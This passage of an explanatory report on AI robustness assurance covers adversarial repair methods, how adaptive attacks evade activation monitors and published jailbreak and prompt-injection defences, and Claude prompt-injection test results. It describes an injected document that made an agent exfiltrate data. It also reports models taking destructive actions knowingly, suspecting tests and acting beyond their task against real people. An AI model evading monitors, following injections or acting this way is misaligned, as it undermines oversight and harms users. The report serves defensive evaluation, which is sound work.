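The plain penalty gives almost all the benefit. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that their method's extra gain is marginal, but argue that its advantage is letting people see which features changed. On photographs of wild animals from unfamiliar camera locations, their method scored 38.1 against the plain penalty's 34.7 on a measure that counts every species equally.

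Training and using the autoencoder added about 5% to the total computing time. The result depends on the autoencoder's settings. With 32 active features instead of 16, accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, fell from 78.5% to 72.0%, although the researchers didn't readjust the penalties. They didn't test the model against deliberate attacks, so the results don't show whether it would resist PGD.

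### Changing activations without retraining

In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) repair a network without changing its weights. They record which units are active on ordinary and attacked inputs, and train a second network to tell the two kinds of record apart. An attribution method then identifies the units that contributed most to the second network's decisions.

If a unit is active only under attack, DeepProv sets its output to zero. It moves the other selected units towards their usual values:

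a_new = a − α(a − a_usual)

If a unit is usually at 2 and an attack raises it to 5, α = 0.5 brings it down to 3.5 and α = 1 returns it to 2. The researchers got the best results with α = 1. (The algorithm printed in the paper has an extra sign term that would push low values the wrong way, but the paper's text describes the version used here.) The researchers keep a change only if it raises accuracy under attack by more than it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Finding the changes took between 2 and 1,400 minutes and averaged 400.

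The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10 before and after a repair that used only PGD attacks to choose the changes. For this network, the researchers also added a detector so that the changes apply only to pictures the detector flags.

| Attack | Kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.94% | 84.67% |
| PGD | White-box, many steps | 3.14% | 63.29% |
| FGSM | White-box, one step | 11.08% | 39.01% |
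| APGD-DLR | White-box, many steps | 4.14% | 25.90% |
| Square | Black-box | 4.14% | 25.25% |
| SPSA | Black-box | 24.05% | 20.00% |
| SIT | Black-box | 0.78% | 9.12% |

Under PGD, the quickly repaired network was more accurate than an adversarially trained network in the same comparison, which scored only 35.20%, even though adversarial training takes more computation. The repair did much less against the other attacks, and accuracy under SPSA fell. Under SIT, the repaired network did no better than guessing among the ten classes.

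### Misleading gradients

A defence can stop PGD by making the gradient useless while leaving the network just as easy to fool. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8 before the classifier sees it. Values of 101 and 102 both become 104. A tiny change like this has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. But an attacker who raises the value by 8, from 101 to 109, still changes what the classifier receives by the full 8, from 104 to 112.

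Athalye and colleagues get past such defences by rounding the picture as usual but computing the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps.

Randomness can also make PGD fail. If a defence resizes each picture at random, a gradient computed for one size may not work for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many random sizes. A third cause is a defence that passes the picture through a network repeatedly. If each pass halves the gradient, only about 10⁻¹⁵ of it is left after 50 passes. The attacker can then rewrite the problem in terms of other variables, much as Wang and colleagues rewrote pixel values when PGD failed on LLaVA.

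Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all presented by their developers as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on misleading gradients. New attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. The other two were the forms of adversarial training described above.

The researchers list five signs that gradients may be misleading:

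- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change, when the attacker could simply replace the whole picture.
- Random changes within the limit, with 100,000 or more tries, find errors that the gradient attack misses.
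- Raising the limit doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

A defence may show none of these signs and still have misleading gradients.

DeepProv's results on ResNet18 match the first two. After the repair, the one-step attack and all three black-box attacks did more damage than PGD. If the researchers attacked the repaired network afresh, this suggests that PGD was no longer getting useful gradients. If they reused pictures made to fool the original network, the repair may simply be fitted to the PGD pictures used to make it. Ben Hmida and colleagues report no attack designed to beat the repair and its detector. Until somebody tries one, the 9.12% under SIT is a better guide to the network's robustness than the 63.29% under PGD, though even the lower figure may be too high.

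### Detectors that read activations

A developer can also monitor the network's activations while it runs and block suspicious inputs, without changing the network. Linear probes, like the one Google DeepMind trained to detect harmful requests, need little extra compute because they only take a weighted sum of activations the model has already computed.

A developer can also use a probe to decide which inputs need a slower check. Suppose a probe flags 99% of attacks and 1% of ordinary requests. If the slower check confirms 95% of the flagged attacks and clears 95% of the flagged ordinary requests, the system blocks about 94% of attacks and 0.05% of ordinary requests.

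These rates hold only for attacks like those in the test. Activation monitors can themselves be evaded. A fair retest therefore has to attack the model and its monitor together, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, do with a detector that reads activations at four stages of an image classifier. Their attacks look for the change δ that maximises

L_class(x + δ, y) − λ L_detect(x + δ, "clean")

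The first loss rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The second loss falls as the detector becomes more confident that the picture is clean, so subtracting it rewards the attack for evading the detector. The researchers limited each pixel change to 8/255 and set λ to 1.

Averaged over three collections of pictures, attacks that took the detector into account cut the classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 9.0%. The detector still had an AUC of 0.877 for telling attacked pictures from clean ones. At the fixed threshold, 70.8% of its decisions were correct, and the other 29.2% were missed attacks or false alarms. The researchers give no score for attacks that ignore the detector, so we can't tell how much these attacks weakened it.

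A stronger attack might do more damage. The one-step attack reduced the AUC to 0.836, while one with 100 steps left it at 0.912. The longer attack may have mainly increased the classifier's error, even after the label was already wrong. Raising λ would put more weight on evading the detector, but the researchers kept λ at 1 throughout.

GraphRectify is mainly meant to adapt a detector when a developer replaces the classifier. When the researchers reused a detector on a new network without adapting it, its AUC was 0.299, meaning it usually rated clean pictures as more suspicious than attacked ones. Adapting it raised its AUC to 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. But the adapted detector has to run both the old and new networks on every picture. A developer who updates a model should test its detector again, whether it was adapted or trained from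 scratch.

### Published language-model defences

Developers have often tested language-model defences only against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates, but in the retest, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

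Two of the defences change the prompt: Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of injections. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers, failed in every case under adaptive attack. Training on one set of attacks gives little protection against new ones, which was also the problem with cascade adversarial training on images.

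Nasr and colleagues also retested four detectors that screen text, including Google's commercial product Model Armor. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. These results show that a detector can score well on familiar attacks and still fail against adaptive ones, but they don't measure how well a monitor on activations would do.

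Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Against MELON, which runs the model a second time to check for injections, the success rate was 76% without information about the defence and 95% with full details. A developer who keeps those details from the people doing the retest may therefore overestimate how well the defence works.

Automated attacks also missed some weaknesses. On selected tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people in a contest with more than 500 entrants found a successful attack in every case. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of safety. The comparison doesn't show that a single expert would beat the search, because the entrants had far more attempts between them than one tester would. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated search can score well without achieving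 the attacker's aim.

Unlike the fixed attacks, the adaptive attackers could revise their attempts after seeing how the system responded, so the increase from 2% to 96% doesn't mean that almost any attempt now works. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computation and didn't try to measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past each defence. A defence that fails their test may still stop people who copy a known attack from the internet, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for that limited purpose.

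### Reading a retest

Suppose an evaluator compares an image classifier with three repaired versions. The old attack reuses the saved pictures that first exposed the weakness. For the new attack, a skilled team gets full details of each version and equal time to attack each one. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label and no detector raises an alarm. The percentages are invented, and each is assumed to come from a separate sample of 500 pictures.

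| Version | Old attack succeeds | New attack succeeds | Clean accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 82% | 84% | 92% | None |
| Trained on the saved pictures | 4% | 80% | 91% | None |
| Trained on fresh attacks | 33% | 38% | 84% | None |
| Detector added | 7% | 45% | 92% | 3% |

The new attack shows that training on the saved pictures mostly hid the weakness, and the difference between 84% and 80% is small enough to be chance. This training looks like the best repair when judged by the old attack alone.

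Training on fresh attacks cut the new attack's success rate by more than half, but the retrained classifier would make about 800 more errors on every 10,000 ordinary pictures. The detector protects somewhat less well and leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but it would wrongly flag about 300 of the same 10,000 pictures. The detector may be the better repair if a person can check the flagged pictures quickly, but if the product has to reject them automatically, users would lose about 300 pictures that were probably fine.

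## Using the findings to decide on release

In the invented retest, a skilled team still succeeded 38% of the time in fooling the classifier trained on fresh attacks. Whether to release it also depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether the developer can keep the model away from the conditions in which it fails.

### From a finding to a decision

If a model falls short of its pass mark, the developer can repair it and test again, restrict how people use it, or withhold it. Suppose injected instructions make an email assistant send private messages to strangers in 2% of attacks, and a repair lowers this only to 1%. The developer could still release a version that drafts messages but can't send them until the user approves. Injections would still affect the drafts, but a leak would also require the user to approve a draft without checking it carefully.

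Inspecting the network can help with this choice by showing how far a fault probably extends. Suppose a classifier mislabels 12 photographs, all containing writing. If ablation shows that the errors depend on heads that read text, the developer can expect similar errors on other pictures with writing and block such pictures. If the errors have nothing to do with the writing, that restriction would exclude many harmless pictures and leave the fault in place. An internal explanation is much weaker support for releasing a model without restrictions, because the same error can often arise through other parts of the network.

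METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, summarises one framework for such decisions. The developer compares the measured risk with fixed tiers, checks how well the safeguards work and adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the results are. It proceeds with development or release only if the risk is acceptable, which someone still has to define.

An assurance case is a written argument that connects a claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains one about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. It has eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. One claim is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. A critic can dispute that claim without rejecting the rest. The same layout would suit a case about prompt injection, with separate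 claims about which attackers matter, how often they succeed and what they could do afterwards.

Numbering the claims also makes it easier to see how doubts add up. If a conclusion needs five claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance, the chance that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

For each new model, Anthropic describes what has changed since the last version of its argument. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likes this approach but fears that it lets a company dismiss each small change and keep using an argument that is no longer credible. A developer who repeatedly updates a classifier runs the same risk by comparing each version only with the previous one. If every update adds half a percentage point to the attack success rate, ten updates add five points, even though no single update looks serious.

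### Setting an operating limit

An operating limit defines the conditions in which people may rely on a system. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* describes how the firm finds such limits. The firm tests a system with natural difficulties, such as fog or a rotated picture, and with deliberate attacks, then marks the points beyond which failure is likely. The case study gives no measurements, so the following example is invented.

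A building site has a camera that detects people at its entrance, and the owner will accept at most 3% missed detections. An evaluator tests the detector on 1,000 pictures at each of four levels of fog:

| Visibility | People missed | Share | Upper 95% limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 8 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 150 metres | 17 | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 100 metres | 24 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 50 metres | 90 | 9.0% | 10.6% |

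When visibility was 100 metres, the detector missed fewer than 3% of people in the test, but the true rate could be as high as 3.4%. The evaluator should therefore set the minimum visibility at 150 metres. The site also needs a way to measure visibility without relying on the detector, and someone to watch the entrance when visibility is below that minimum.

Internal evidence can show that a table like this covers fewer cases than it seems to. Suppose heatmaps highlight the reflective jackets that most people on the site wear, and the detector misses many more people once the evaluator edits the jackets out. The 150-metre limit then applies only to people in reflective jackets. Without the heatmaps, the evaluator might not have thought to test people without the jackets.

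A limit based on fog does not protect the detector from deliberate attacks on a clear day. An evaluator should measure robustness to both natural conditions and deliberate attacks, because the vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained were far more robust to common kinds of damage than to PGD attacks. Advai's *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry* therefore seems to overstate its case when it presents deliberate attacks as a reliable way to assess robustness to natural conditions too. Advai also warns that greater resilience may reduce accuracy, and that the system needs reassessment whenever the model changes or new data come in.

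### What Advai's case studies disclose

All these case studies are the company's own accounts, including those on the UK government's website. Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* covers a system that checks whether a face matches the right person and whether a live person is in front of the camera. Advai found biases related to beards, glasses and sex, and recommended more varied training data. The case study mentions "feature space attacks" and features that unduly influenced the model, which suggests that the testers looked at the network's internals, but it doesn't explain the method or give any error rates. Testers could also have found the problem with beards without looking inside the model, by comparing errors for people with and without them.

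In December 2023, Advai's *Robustness Assurance Framework for Guardrail Implementation in Large Language Models (LLMs)* described a service that finds attacks on several language models and uses them to "immunise" a client's model against similar ones. Advai concedes that it can't guarantee full protection and says its measures "simply skew the risk calculation in favour of deploying" the model. A client would need to know by how much, and should also ask how the protected model did against attackers who knew about the protection, since Nasr and colleagues got past most of the published defences they retested that way.

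The most detailed account comes from the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore, which published Advai's test of CheckMate. CheckMate is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that lets people send in suspicious messages and pictures. A language-model agent searches the web, scans links and writes a short verdict. One danger is that a scammer could make small changes to a message so that CheckMate calls it genuine.

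Advai started with 450 prompts from existing and internal collections, most of them prompt injections. Its experts then wrote 386 prompts, and a language model produced 380 more, which led to 1,112 queries. The work took 137 hours, including 115 hours of human evaluation. Advai tested text and pictures separately but looked only at CheckMate's inputs and outputs.

The account describes CheckMate as resilient to a variety of attacks but doesn't include the number that succeeded. Even if all 386 handwritten prompts failed, a determined scammer might find another that works.

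Advai credits CheckMate's resilience more to its design than to its language model. The design includes separate reviews of inputs and outputs, and users can't hold a long conversation with the agent. The explanation is plausible, but Advai didn't test the components separately. A tester could check it by repeating the attacks with the reviews switched off or with a different language model.

In the test, scores on the existing benchmark collections were not a strong indicator of how robust CheckMate was, because its instructions and reviews made it behave differently from a plain language model. Advai also points out that a scam message has to fool the intended victim as well as CheckMate. An attacker therefore can't use nonsense text that works only on the model, which rules out many of the attacks a gradient search would find.

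### Prompt injection tests on Claude

Anthropic publishes far more numbers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety, gives results from two tests by the security company Gray Swan. One test uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several other models. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. This was the best result for any Claude model so far. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company.

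The other test uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It makes 200 attempts in each scenario. Anthropic reports the results with and without "prompt injection probes", which flag text in a tool's output that looks like an injected instruction. In the table, every model reasons in writing before it acts.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
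|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the competition attacks, but Shade succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. Without probes, Shade succeeded about 30 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Sonnet 5. Someone who saw only the competition results could easily choose the wrong model for a coding agent.

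The probes stopped 78% of the attempts that would have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but they prevented every success in only 13 of the 31 scenarios where Shade had otherwise succeeded. The remaining successes must have clustered in certain scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would produce at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but that happened in only 18. A developer should find out what those 18 have in common, because an operating limit that excluded them might work better than a general improvement to the model.

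Shade had trained on the test scenarios and had many attempts at each, advantages that most real attackers lack. But it had trained against earlier models and was not updated for the new ones, so an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 and its probes might do better.

In its coding product, Anthropic combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get through when the misses are unrelated, but 10% get through when both layers miss the same attacks. A reader therefore needs to know how often attacks get past the two layers together.

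Figures from different reports may not be comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the reported results. The card also corrects an error in earlier Shade results, in which some models labelled "without thinking" had reasoned before acting.

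A product can also have weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss. VentureBeat describes an attack on Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with files on a user's computer. The security firm PromptArmor hid an instruction in a document, and the model sent private data out through an Anthropic web address that the product's security settings allowed. The attack worked with two Claude models. Tighter rules about what the product may send to that address could have stopped the leak even though the model followed the instruction.

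### Internal methods before a release

Anthropic calls its injection detectors "probes", but the passage of the card that introduces them doesn't say whether they read the model's activations or only the text. The card covers white-box analysis separately, in a section on the reliability of its alignment assessment. The executive summary doesn't tie any of the main release decisions to evidence from inside the network.

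In an earlier card, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding matters for the model's safety, but it doesn't explain a misclassification or a successful prompt injection.

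Internal evidence may become more useful as models get better at recognising tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest Fable and Mythos models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and lists interpretability research among the evidence it draws on. A model that suspects a test might resist an injection it would follow in ordinary use. An evaluator could look for activations associated with that suspicion, suppress them and see whether the attack succeeds more often.

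Anthropic's clearest release restrictions related to prompt manipulation concern jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests in return for a wider safety margin, citing the model's greater cyber abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar margin against jailbreaks as temporary. By the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic was recording about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were just as robust.

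Most company policies don't treat prompt injection alone as a reason to withhold a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies. The thresholds it describes concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A model could stay below all of these thresholds and still leak a user's email in response to an injected prompt.

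thezvi asks of Anthropic's cyber and biology tests what result would have changed the company's mind. The same question applies to prompt injection. The Fable 5.1 card presents the Shade results as an improvement on Fable 5, which tells a reader that the new model is no worse but not how bad a result would have delayed its release.

Outside testers can check the company's judgment, but only if the company cooperates. The UK's AI Security Institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, but it tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute has also been testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and its early access to models depends on voluntary agreements.

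### What rules and guidance ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article doesn't require them to inspect activations or explain failures. Authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found other tests and documents insufficient. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify internal methods for that either.

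The high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge of the model. It covers adversarial examples, poisoning and prompt injection. An evaluator can use its terms to specify an attacker precisely, but the taxonomy is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

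The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closer to requiring internal evidence. It sets out how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness, for example by proving that no input change below a certain size can alter a label. Such a proof normally needs access to the weights. But following the standard is voluntary, and a proof that a label is stable doesn't show whether the network produced it for a good reason. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a certificate under it is little evidence of how well a particular classifier resists attack.

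The UK has focused on building a market for testers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies offering AI assurance in the UK, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent testing firms were a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap sets out how the government will support them and doesn't prescribe tests for developers.

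In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute called for new technical practices because AI had outpaced several existing ones. It hopes its work with developers will lead to best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it is not trying to mandate requirements.

*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian guidance from November 2026, covers the dangers of testing AI agents for cyber abilities, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off. It advises evaluators to limit what an agent can access, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and practise shutting the test down. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards to contain the agent. The same precautions make sense for a prompt injection test, where the evaluator tries to make an agent do something harmful.

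*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which some of the institute's agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

None of these rules or documents requires a developer to show what happens inside a model before releasing it, so a developer who wants to rely on internal evidence must decide how to present it and how much checking it needs.

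### An assurance record for a checkout classifier

Suppose a supermarket wants to use a CLIP-based classifier at its self-service checkouts to recognise 60 kinds of loose fruit and vegetables. A shopper might stick the word "onions" on a bag of avocados to pay less. The supermarket counts an attack on one kind of produce as reliable if it works in at least five of ten tries. The details and results in this record are invented.

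| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The checkout misidentifies at most 2% of ordinary items, and shoppers can use written labels to pass off at most 2 of the 60 kinds reliably as something cheaper. |
| Attacker | A shopper who can attach any printed or handwritten label and practise on an open CLIP model at home, but can't alter the camera or software. Three testers play this part for two weeks, with full details of the defences. |
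| Access | The evaluator can read and change the weights and activations and compute gradients. |
| Internal finding | Six attention heads in the later layers attend to writing and pass on the word. |
| Causal check | Ablating the six heads corrects 216 of 300 errors caused by printed labels and 120 of 300 caused by handwriting. The best of 99 random sets from the same layers corrects 51 of the printed-label errors. |
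| Retest after removing the heads | Reliable attacks fall from 41 kinds of produce to 10. The classifier makes 26 errors on 2,000 ordinary items. |
| Operating limit | A separate text detector sends any item with visible writing to a member of staff. The checkout may use only the camera and lighting from the test. |
| Retest with the limit in place | The testers find a reliable attack on one kind of produce. Staff have to check 3% of ordinary items. |
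| Remaining risk | Faint lettering still works on that one kind. Nobody has tested printed patches or pictures of other vegetables. |
| Decision | Release with the operating limit. |
| What triggers a new test | A change to the classifier, text detector, camera, lighting or range of produce; a report of a new trick; or an unexplained gap between stock and sales. |

The pass mark is based on how many kinds of produce are open to attack, because a shopper who finds a label that fools the classifier can use it every week. Removing the heads was not enough to meet the pass mark, since ten kinds remained open to attack. The error rate on ordinary items was acceptable, as the classifier's 26 errors put the true rate below about 1.8% with 95% confidence.

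The causal check had already suggested this would happen. Ablating the heads corrected 72% of the errors from printed labels but only 40% of those from handwriting, so the words were clearly also influencing the answer through other parts of the network. That gave the supermarket a reason to add a defence outside the network before spending more time on the heads.

The operating limit has to depend on something the system can detect without relying on the classifier's label, which is why the one in the record uses a separate text detector. The supermarket could not have protected the ten vulnerable kinds by asking staff to check them whenever they appeared on the screen, because if the attack works, the screen shows onions and nobody knows that there are avocados in the bag.

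The supermarket may not have needed to remove the heads. Blurring the text worked better than removing heads in every CLIP model that Hufe and colleagues compared, and the text detector might be enough on its own here too. The record supports releasing the checkout in its tested form, but not the claim that both defences are necessary. The testers could check this by restoring the six heads and repeating the attacks with only the detector in place.

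After release, the supermarket can look for missed attacks by comparing stock with sales. If a shop receives 1,000 kilograms of avocados and can account for only 930 as sold, spoiled or still on the shelf, some of the other 70 may have gone through the checkout as onions. Ordinary theft or a faulty lamp that makes avocados hard to recognise could also explain the gap. RAND, a research organisation, notes that attacks on military AI are also hard to distinguish from ordinary malfunctions. The new test should therefore include ordinary pictures from that shop as well as new attacks, and staff should check loose avocados by hand until the supermarket has the results.
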